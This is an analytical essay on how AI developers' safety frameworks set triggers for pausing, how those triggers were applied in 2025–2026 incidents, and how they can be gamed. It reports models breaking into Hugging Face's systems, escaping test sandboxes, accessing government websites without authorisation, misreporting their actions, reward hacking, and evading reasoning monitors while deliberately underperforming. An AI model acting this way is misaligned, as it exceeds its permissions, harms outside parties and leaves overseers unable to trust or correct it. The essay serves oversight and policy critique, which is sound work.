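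Critics object, with some reason, that Anthropic presented the pause as binding and that people relied on it. When Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy in 2024, it said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which sounds more like a promise than a statement of current intentions. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He doesn't say how many had the pause in mind, but anyone who turned down another job because of it can't easily undo that choice.

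Anthropic's account of what the policy achieved also supports the critics. Anthropic says the policy made its staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Both effects depended on people expecting Anthropic to keep its word. As in the flood plain problem, the promise did much of its good in advance, and by 2026 keeping it looked more burdensome than dropping it. People who have seen that happen once have less reason to believe the commitments in the new appendix.

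Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it announced the change and its reasons openly. It also made the change before reaching the higher levels, so it didn't break a promise that had already come due. But only two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an automated research threshold, while warning that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. A crossing would have required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing the wrong goals, which is less demanding than a pause. Even so, a company that rewrites its conditions as its models approach them will struggle to persuade people that the models' progress didn't prompt the change.

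### How other developers treat their competitors

OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information that supports its claim to be so.

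This clause is more precise than either of Anthropic's earlier escape clauses, and its last condition sets a minimum, though one that depends on the least careful developer. If a competitor releases a dangerous model with no monitoring, OpenAI could cut most of its own monitoring and still be the more protective of the two. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would then prevent a large cut.

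Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called "critical capability levels", with tests meant to give warning before a model reaches them. In the first version, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development, or add other protections, if a model triggered those warnings before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Anthropic moved to a similar position a year later.

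| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2024–25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model crosses one of four thresholds | A model reaches High or Critical in one of three areas | A model reaches a critical capability level |
| Action | The company's own plan, with a stricter recommendation for the industry | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Safeguards, and a safety argument that a company body accepts before general release |
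| Halting development | Required in two situations that depend on competitors | Required at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | On hold, or other protective steps (2024 version) |
| If a competitor is careless | No duty to delay | May lower its safeguards, but must stay more protective | May affect whether it adopts the measures |
| Amendment | The board approves changes after consulting the trust | The chief executive or a delegate decides, after advice. A review is due at least once a year. | Expected to change as research advances |

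METR lists promises to halt development among the common elements of developers' policies. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in 2023 to halt development in some circumstances. OpenAI's promise is now firmer than Anthropic's on paper, because its requirement to halt for a Critical model doesn't depend on what competitors are doing unless OpenAI uses its competitor clause.

Both companies have weak amendment rules. Anthropic has to publish each new version, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect, so readers can see what the company loosened but may get no warning. Neither company rules out loosening a condition while one of its models is close to meeting it, whereas the refund agent's record forbids such a change.

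### Conditions on training

More recently, both companies have proposed conditions on the process of AI development as well as on individual models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries.

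The training run itself triggers the duty here, so nobody has to decide first whether a model has crossed a threshold. This removes the ambiguity that Anthropic complained about. The duty also covers the period before release, when a model that can attack computer systems may already be dangerous. But the condition changes very little if a developer can write a few pages of documentation and carry on, so it needs a standard for what the documents must show and someone with the power to reject them.

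In his November essay, Amodei calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But he wants development to go more slowly, and proposes laws that include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He believes that AI can be built safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't say what evidence would trigger that promise. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but doesn't really argue for it. Without that argument, it is hard to work out what finding would change Amodei's mind.

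Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). OpenAI has called for limits that all the leading developers would share. Each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past the next limit. Shared limits would answer the objection that a company that holds back for safety only lets a less careful competitor take the lead. But the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be or what a developer would have to do to pass it, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out.

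## What happened when thresholds were reached?

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic announced that it was applying its third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, for the first time, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. It did not know whether the new model, Claude Opus 4, needed that level.

### Safeguards adopted as a precaution

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's rule at the time required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, if a model reached a capability threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The safeguards on use limited help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3, but warned that later models might. It had not reached a conclusion about Opus 4.

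Anthropic presented the decision as a voluntary precaution, and its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. But the second half of the rule may have left it no choice, because it required ASL-3 unless Anthropic could show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. Either way, Anthropic acted because of the written condition, and it did not cite an accident.

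Anthropic also reported no delay to the release. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company decided to start work on ASL-3 while Sonnet 3.7 was still its most recent model. This is the kind of planning that Karnofsky hoped advance commitments would encourage.

The safeguards included filters that check users' requests and the model's answers in real time, and payments to outsiders who find ways around them. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, which gives staff more time to notice a theft because a model's files are so large. A one-terabyte file, for example, takes about 28 hours to copy at 10 megabytes a second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte a second.

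Anthropic wrote that it "may remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. It set no deadline for deciding and didn't say what evidence it would need. These omissions matter little here, since an unnecessary filter uses some computing and blocks a few harmless questions.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 are harder to interpret because the company was responding to both a break-in by its models and evidence that another model might have reached a Critical threshold.

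In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. They used a malicious dataset to run their own code at Hugging Face, then spread through its internal systems and took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion the week before without knowing which model was responsible.

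OpenAI's framework had no threshold for an event like this, because its thresholds describe what a model can do. OpenAI had rated Sol, one of the models involved, High in cyber ability. The framework would have required OpenAI to halt development at Critical, the next level up.

OpenAI responded by stopping research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI reported that it restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then decided separately whether each kind of work could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

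On August 18 OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Fortune also reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns. Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the break-in "in order to harden our training infrastructure". In this later, more specific explanation, the break-in was the main cause of the two-week pause.

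### Astra's Critical rating

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. It based this conclusion on several days of tests and expert opinion, and announced it the next day.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped research runs that could execute code or use the internet, then restored them case by case | The Hugging Face break-in |
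| July–August | Paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release, for two weeks | The break-in |
| August 7 | Paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements | Astra might be Critical |
| August 18 | Confirmed that its largest planned run was still on hold | It wanted more evidence of alignment |
| August 28 | Restarted that run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
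| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical | Further tests |
| September 3 | Released Astra, with its strongest cyber functions limited to testers | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient |

The August 7 restrictions came from the framework. The new security requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the model's files. Monitoring also began for every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. By August 18, some Astra training met the requirements, but a significant number of workloads were still paused.

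In the following weeks OpenAI collected stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-defended browser opened a file. It also got from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system.

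Under the framework, a model can reach Critical by developing such attacks against "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described successes against a browser and an operating system, so someone still had to judge whether that counted as "many", and in this case the judgement went against OpenAI's commercial interest.

The framework's strongest promise was to halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. That promise seems never to have applied, because OpenAI never publicly described Astra as Critical while also describing its safeguards as inadequate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that the August finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI gave Astra that classification on September 1 and said in the same announcement that the model's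 safeguards were good enough for release.

OpenAI deserves credit for restricting Astra before it had confirmed the rating. But a company that decides when to confirm a rating can delay confirmation until its safeguards are ready. The Astra case is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will slow down when it suspects a threshold has been reached, but much weaker evidence that it would halt development if it couldn't find adequate safeguards.

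### What the delay cost, and what OpenAI released

Astra came out 27 days after the August 7 announcement. OpenAI had not published a release date, so outsiders can't tell how many of those days were a delay. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

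OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also prevent people who defend computer systems from doing some legitimate work on finding and fixing security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. A small group of testers received the strongest functions first, and OpenAI planned to widen access for defensive work later.

The safeguards had improved but were still far from perfect. When OpenAI tested the models with requests for forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once in ten tries. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI also uses other filters and monitors for suspicious accounts.

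OpenAI also checked whether Astra would repeat what had happened at Hugging Face by giving it hard tasks in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but how far it rules out such attacks by Astra depends on how many tests OpenAI ran.

Astra was harder to supervise than Sol in one respect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of trouble, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but this is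 less reassuring if Astra is also better at hiding what it does.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, pointing out that most of the evasion occurred when it had told the model to evade. That argument is reasonable, but OpenAI's September announcements include no condition for reversing the release, such as a number of successful evasions in ordinary use that would make OpenAI withdraw the model or restrict it further.

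### The largest training run resumes

While its largest run was on hold, OpenAI used smaller ones to test its safeguards and look for more evidence of alignment. But it attributed the August 28 restart to the new safety and security requirements. Good alignment results for Astra, published in the same announcement, may also have influenced the decision, but OpenAI didn't connect them to the restart, and the run was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

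Less than a month later, OpenAI stopped again. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that it paused training of its most advanced models in the week before September 28. It had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Almost any restart would seem to meet this condition, because OpenAI could add one safeguard of any kind and declare itself confident.

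The second pause suggests that the August requirements left some problems unsolved. It doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too early, because the September disclosures may have described actions from before the restart.

### A model shelved for its behaviour

OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. However, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

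Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI did not publish a threshold that outsiders could compare with the results. When it released the first Astra, it mentioned an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees may use it, but it's unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed that evaluation or a later one.

Reports also differed on what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont described a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release the model. Zeff also reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would concentrate on making later, more capable models safer. A cancellation would explain why OpenAI stated no restart condition.

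This was an expensive decision about a finished product, and none of the framework's capability thresholds required it. It counts in OpenAI's favour, but it would be more useful as a precedent if other people could predict the next such decision. Since OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, it could write the comparison down:

> We will run each new model and the model it would replace on the same 10,000 tasks. If the new model misreports its actions or exceeds its permissions in at least 24 more tasks than the old one, we will not release it.

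If both models misbehave in 1% of tasks, this rule would block the new one by chance in about 5% of comparisons. Each new model could be slightly worse than the last without being blocked, so OpenAI should also compare each one with the first.

### Anthropic's pauses after incidents

On July 30 Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by another Claude model, which the institute had deliberately given internet access.

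Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber evaluations. Before restarting its own, it built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It moved the riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes. Outside evaluators had to accept new practices, such as checking before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. They should also confirm that every task can be solved, because an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the permitted area.

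Anthropic also paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by August 31, but some environments still needed a manual review and others needed an improved monitor.

In October Anthropic went further and cut live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The cut applies to all internal evaluations until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the less serious behaviour that prompted the cut, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a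 restriction to reach data that required payment. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, but Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

The October findings involved milder incidents than those in July but led to a broader restriction. According to the Korean summary, the actions took place during ordinary tasks, such as searching the web and filling in forms. After the July incidents, Anthropic could assume that the danger was concentrated in cyber tests, where models practise attacks. The October findings undermined that assumption, so it made sense to restrict other evaluations as well. The drawback of testing without the live internet is that a model may behave differently on copies of websites, so Anthropic will learn less about how it acts on real ones.

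### Conditions for restarting

The companies gave restart conditions for most of these stops, but the conditions varied widely in how clearly they determined when a restart could happen.

| Stopped work | Condition for restarting | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's riskier training environments, August | Manual review of some, an improved monitor for others | What a reviewer must find |
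| Astra workloads, August | Each moves to an environment that meets the new security requirements | Whether outsiders could check the requirements |
| OpenAI's largest run, August | More evidence of alignment | How much evidence, and from which tests |
| OpenAI's most advanced training, September | Confidence in additional safeguards | Almost everything |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's release, September | None | Whether a corrected version could come out |
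| Live internet in Anthropic's evaluations, October | Confirmation of security and monitoring measures | Who confirms them, and by what test |

The conditions are most specific for work that a company can divide into many small parts, where an engineer can check one environment at a time and reject it with little loss. They are vaguest for the largest training runs, where a firm condition could halt an expensive project for months. Those are also the runs for which a company has the strongest reason to persuade itself that the evidence is good enough.

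Anthropic showed earlier in 2026 that specific conditions can work on a fairly large scale. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month after it found faults faster than it could fix them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after repairs. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

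That was a considerable cost, and no capability threshold required it. Across both companies, written thresholds explain the ASL-3 safeguards and the restrictions on Astra, while most of the other stops followed incidents or signs of bad behaviour. A developer could cover incidents with a published condition of its own:

> If a model enters an outside system without permission, the security director must, within one hour, stop every run that uses the same kind of sandbox. A run may restart once the cause is fixed and our most capable model has failed to escape from its sandbox in 1,000 attempts.

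Even if a thousand escape attempts failed, the escape rate could still be up to 0.3%, so the developer should keep monitoring the runs after they restart. The condition would also need an exception for security staff who have to run a model to investigate the break-in.

### What outsiders don't see

Most of what the public knows about these stops comes from the companies, sometimes months later. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks, probably including the week the article appeared. In the same announcement, it said that in February it had discarded three days of training on another model, Mythos Preview. The model had been learning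 to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly, so Anthropic restored a version from before this began.

A company can also miss events in its own records. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of cyber tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed a fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to someone else's system in January. Anthropic discovered it only in August, while preparing files for METR, so it didn't know about the incident in February when it judged that the model had not crossed the company's automated research threshold. The incident might not have changed that judgement, but it would surely have mattered to a decision about testing the model near the internet. After the August discovery, Anthropic searched about 481 million records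 and found nothing else as serious.

Alarms also do not always lead to action. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Critics allege a more serious failure to act over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI disputes the allegation.

These gaps make it impossible to calculate how often developers keep their conditions. If a company announces five stops in a year, outsiders can't tell whether its conditions required only those five or another 15 that it didn't make. To show which, the company would have to publish the date and outcome of every threshold review, including those after which it changed nothing.

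## How do vague or gameable triggers fail?

Publishing every threshold review wouldn't be enough if people disagreed about what the thresholds meant. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, it explained its decisions about safeguards in some detail. Within a week, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules.

### One clause, two readings

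GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

At the High level, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the rule covers only models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed the model lacked this ability and called its own wording "ambiguous".

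The wording comes from a table in which OpenAI lists each capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards it requires. A separate table covers long-range autonomy. Each side would have to read them roughly as follows:

| Wording in the framework | The critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | OpenAI treated the model as High, so the requirements apply | The same |
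| Risk: "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that can get past OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of every other risk | This explains why the safeguards exist | This limits when OpenAI needs them |
| Safeguards: "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" | Every High cyber model in wide internal use needs them | Only a model that also has long-range autonomy needs them |
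| Long-range autonomy: require a "misalignment" safeguards report if the model is High in any area | Autonomous models already have a rule, so the cyber rule must cover others too | Safeguards against misalignment go together with autonomy |

The critics have the better argument. The column that describes the danger mentions autonomy, but the column of requirements doesn't. The framework also lists a model's inability to act autonomously as one argument a developer can use to show that a misaligned model would be safe. OpenAI could have made that argument in a safeguards report, where its Safety Advisory Group would have had to judge the evidence. Instead, OpenAI used it to argue that it didn't need the report.

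OpenAI may well have intended the meaning it now claims. The safeguards address only one risk in the table, which involves autonomy, and they would do little good for a model that can't act alone for long. But nobody outside the company could have known in January that this was the intended meaning. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

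OpenAI's reading also depends on measuring long-range autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes. Some of the evidence it published pointed against its reading. US government testers saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours on hard cyber tasks, and OpenAI wrote that its own cyber tests suggested better "long-horizon autonomy". Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had already reported OpenAI's view that cyber abilities were rising partly because models could work alone for longer.

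OpenAI treated two similar uncertainties about GPT-5.3-Codex in opposite ways. It added cyber safeguards because it couldn't rule out a dangerous level of ability, but left out the misalignment safeguards because it hadn't seen enough evidence of autonomy. It monitored the model's use inside the company only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report. None of this proves that the model could run an attack from start to finish by itself.

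A redrafted clause could leave only the critics' reading:

> If a model is High in cybersecurity, or we can't rule out that it is, we must have safeguards against misalignment in place before more than 100 employees use it. This applies whether or not the model has long-range autonomy.

If OpenAI prefers its own reading, it could replace the last sentence:

> This applies only to models with long-range autonomy. We will assume that a model has it unless the model has failed at least 45 of 50 tasks that take an expert more than eight hours.

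Both versions also replace "large-scale" with a number. The second version is weaker, but it is still usable because missing evidence about autonomy now counts against the model.

The retailer can't foresee every ambiguity, but it can decide in advance how to resolve them. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it. Similarly, the decision record could state that the stricter reading applies until someone amends the text. If the agent refunds the person who gave a gift instead of the person who returned it, and staff can't agree on whether the giver is "the wrong person", the refund counts as an error for now.

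### Clear numbers with unclear limits

OpenAI faced a similar dispute in July, after its models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several experts who thought the models had reached the Critical threshold. One part of that threshold requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading, but acknowledged that this phrase left room for dispute. The phrase might require a more serious flaw than those used in the break-in, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

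Taken literally, the phrase would exclude a model that found only the most serious flaws, which can't be what OpenAI wanted. The wording "including at least one flaw that gives full control of the operating system" would be easier to apply. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models had met the Critical standard.

Even a rule with an exact number can leave unclear which models it applies to. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's account of a rule that the developer xAI published in August 2025. The rule barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit.

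That second score may be genuine, but it is weak evidence. If the test had 1,000 questions, a model with a true rate of 50% would score 49% or lower more than a quarter of the time. When it wrote the rule, xAI could have required a score far enough below the limit to rule out luck and listed any exempt models.

### Four definitions of automated research

A company can also change the threshold itself. Anthropic has done this repeatedly with its threshold for models that automate AI research:

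| Version | A model crosses the threshold if | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | It can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic (lower threshold), or dramatically speed up AI progress (higher threshold) | Two levels make it clearer which safeguards each one needs |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a general rewrite of the policy |
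| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help | The new wording better reflects what Anthropic meant |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much | Steady or slowing progress shouldn't count, even if it would be much slower without AI |

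The most important change came in February, when Anthropic dropped the lower of its two thresholds. GovAI points out that version 3.0 defined its threshold the way Anthropic had previously measured the higher one. It was already becoming hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the lower threshold, which would have required Anthropic to write a case that it had dealt with the risks. After the rewrite, the nearest threshold was much further away, and such a case was only a recommendation for the industry as a whole.

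Anthropic's April change made the threshold easier to reach in one respect, and its July change reversed this. Suppose AI progress ran at 10 units a year before AI contributed much to it. A chip shortage would now cut the rate to 4 without AI tools, but with them it stays at 10. February's definition isn't met, because it requires 20 units in a year. April's probably is, because 10 is more than twice the rate without AI tools. July's isn't, because it again requires 20.

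Anthropic explained the July change well. The threshold is meant to detect AI progress that speeds up further AI progress, and steady progress is weak evidence of that. Still, anyone applying the April or July definition has to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Two honest people could put the figure at 4 and 6 respectively, and so disagree about whether progress had doubled. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

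### Correction or retreat?

Anthropic also changed a security requirement shortly before having to meet it. Its ASL-3 standard for protecting models from theft had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated, state-controlled insiders from the threats it covered. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-controlled ones. It activated ASL-3 on May 22.

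Anthropic explained that the danger from weapons advice comes from many people using a model without its filters. It added that a trick that defeats the filters for everyone is more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That is reasonable up to a point, although one employee who published a stolen model would also give everyone an unfiltered copy. The timing is harder to defend, since outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic narrowed the standard because insiders posed little risk or because it couldn't have met the old standard by May 22.

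Some changes to a trigger are honest corrections, and a company that could never make them would have to keep its early mistakes. An outsider can distinguish a correction from a retreat by asking who proposed the change, whether it came before the result it affects, and whether the company explained it.

Knowing who proposed a change doesn't help much with Anthropic, because under its current policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose every change. Both also approve its Risk Reports, so they have an interest in rules they can meet. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, Karnofsky argued for February's rewrite and had not worked at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Someone who didn't make a promise may find it easier to admit that the promise was a mistake, but also easier to drop it. A proposal from an outside reviewer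 would be more convincing.

The timing is more informative. OpenAI published its interpretation of the autonomy clause in the same document that announced the model, so the clarification couldn't have come before the result. OpenAI promised clearer wording in a future version, which it was still preparing six months later, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic made its insider change before the activation, but by then the company had probably known for weeks what it could and couldn't protect.

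The timing of a change in definition matters more than the explanation for it, because a company can nearly always find a plausible explanation. Publishing the result under both definitions is more useful. If the retailer decides that refunds for lost parcels shouldn't count as errors, finance could report both totals for the next six months, such as "12 errors under the old rule, 9 under the new one." The old rule would still determine whether the trigger is met during that period, and everyone could see how much difference the change makes.

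### Reasons not to declare a crossing

Clear, stable wording won't help if the person applying it doesn't want the threshold to be crossed. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave this as one reason for the rewrite. Gallagher quotes him as saying the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Declaring a threshold crossed could have forced Anthropic to pause while its competitors continued.

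Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions under this pressure. He is not a neutral judge, but even if he is right, the problem remains. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* notes that the company calls the uncertainty around its thresholds a "zone of ambiguity". In that zone, two reasonable people can reach opposite conclusions, and pressure can determine which one prevails without anyone lying.

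Some invented numbers show how strong the pressure can be. Suppose a developer thinks the chance that its model has crossed a threshold is q. Declaring a crossing costs it C. If it stays silent about a real crossing, outsiders find out with probability d, and this costs it F. A developer that cares only about its own losses declares a crossing if

> C < q × d × F

Suppose a developer that declares a trigger met has to pause, which costs it $500 million. If it hides that the trigger has been met, it has a 25% chance of being discovered, which would cost it $1 billion. Staying silent therefore costs at most $250 million on average, so the developer says nothing even if it is certain the trigger has been met. If a declaration instead led to extra monitoring that cost $50 million, the developer would declare once it was more than 20% sure.

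A harsh consequence can therefore produce less safety than a mild one, because nobody triggers it. Anthropic reduced the pressure not to declare by removing its general commitment to pause, but a declaration now has weaker consequences. Raising d, the chance of discovery, would make silence unattractive without weakening the consequence. At a 90% chance of discovery, the developer in the example would declare a $500 million crossing once it was about 56% sure.

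### Ways to stay under a threshold

Someone who wants to avoid a trigger can choose which test result to submit. Suppose the refund agent gets 3% of refunds wrong, which is enough that it should be stopped. In a random sample of 400, it has a 34% chance of staying within the limit of 10 errors. If the head of customer service can draw three samples and submit the best one, the chance rises to 72%. Each sample is genuine, so an auditor who sees only the one submitted will find nothing wrong. The decision record partly prevents this by having finance draw the sample, but it should also require finance to keep every sample it draws.

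A large payment can also be split to get around a limit. If the agent's limit is $200, a customer who is owed $350 could get two refunds of $175. Each payment is within the rules, and a supplier that wanted to send fewer cases to staff might even see this as an improvement. The retailer should apply the limit to the total refunded on each order instead of to each payment.

Developers can divide releases in the same way. If a policy requires new safety tests whenever an update raises a model's score by 20%, three updates that each raise it by 15% will raise it by 52% in total without any new tests. The policy should compare each update with the last version that had full tests.

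Triggers can also fail when a developer decides whether old tests cover a new version. Gallagher reports that Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode on February 12, 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further safety evaluations.

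A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update. If so, people used a new model for a week while Google pointed to tests of an old one. The inference isn't proven, and the extra evaluations may have been thorough. But Google could have settled the question by publishing them on the day of the update.

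People can also underreport errors. Suppose staff find 14 wrong refunds in 400, and a supervisor relabels five of them as "goodwill gestures". The count falls to nine and the agent stays in use. The supervisor can do this honestly, because shops do give goodwill refunds and it can be unclear which refunds qualify. Relabelling is more tempting if the person who reports a fault then has to approve refunds by hand all weekend. Finance should count goodwill refunds too, and investigate if their number jumps after a threshold comes into force.

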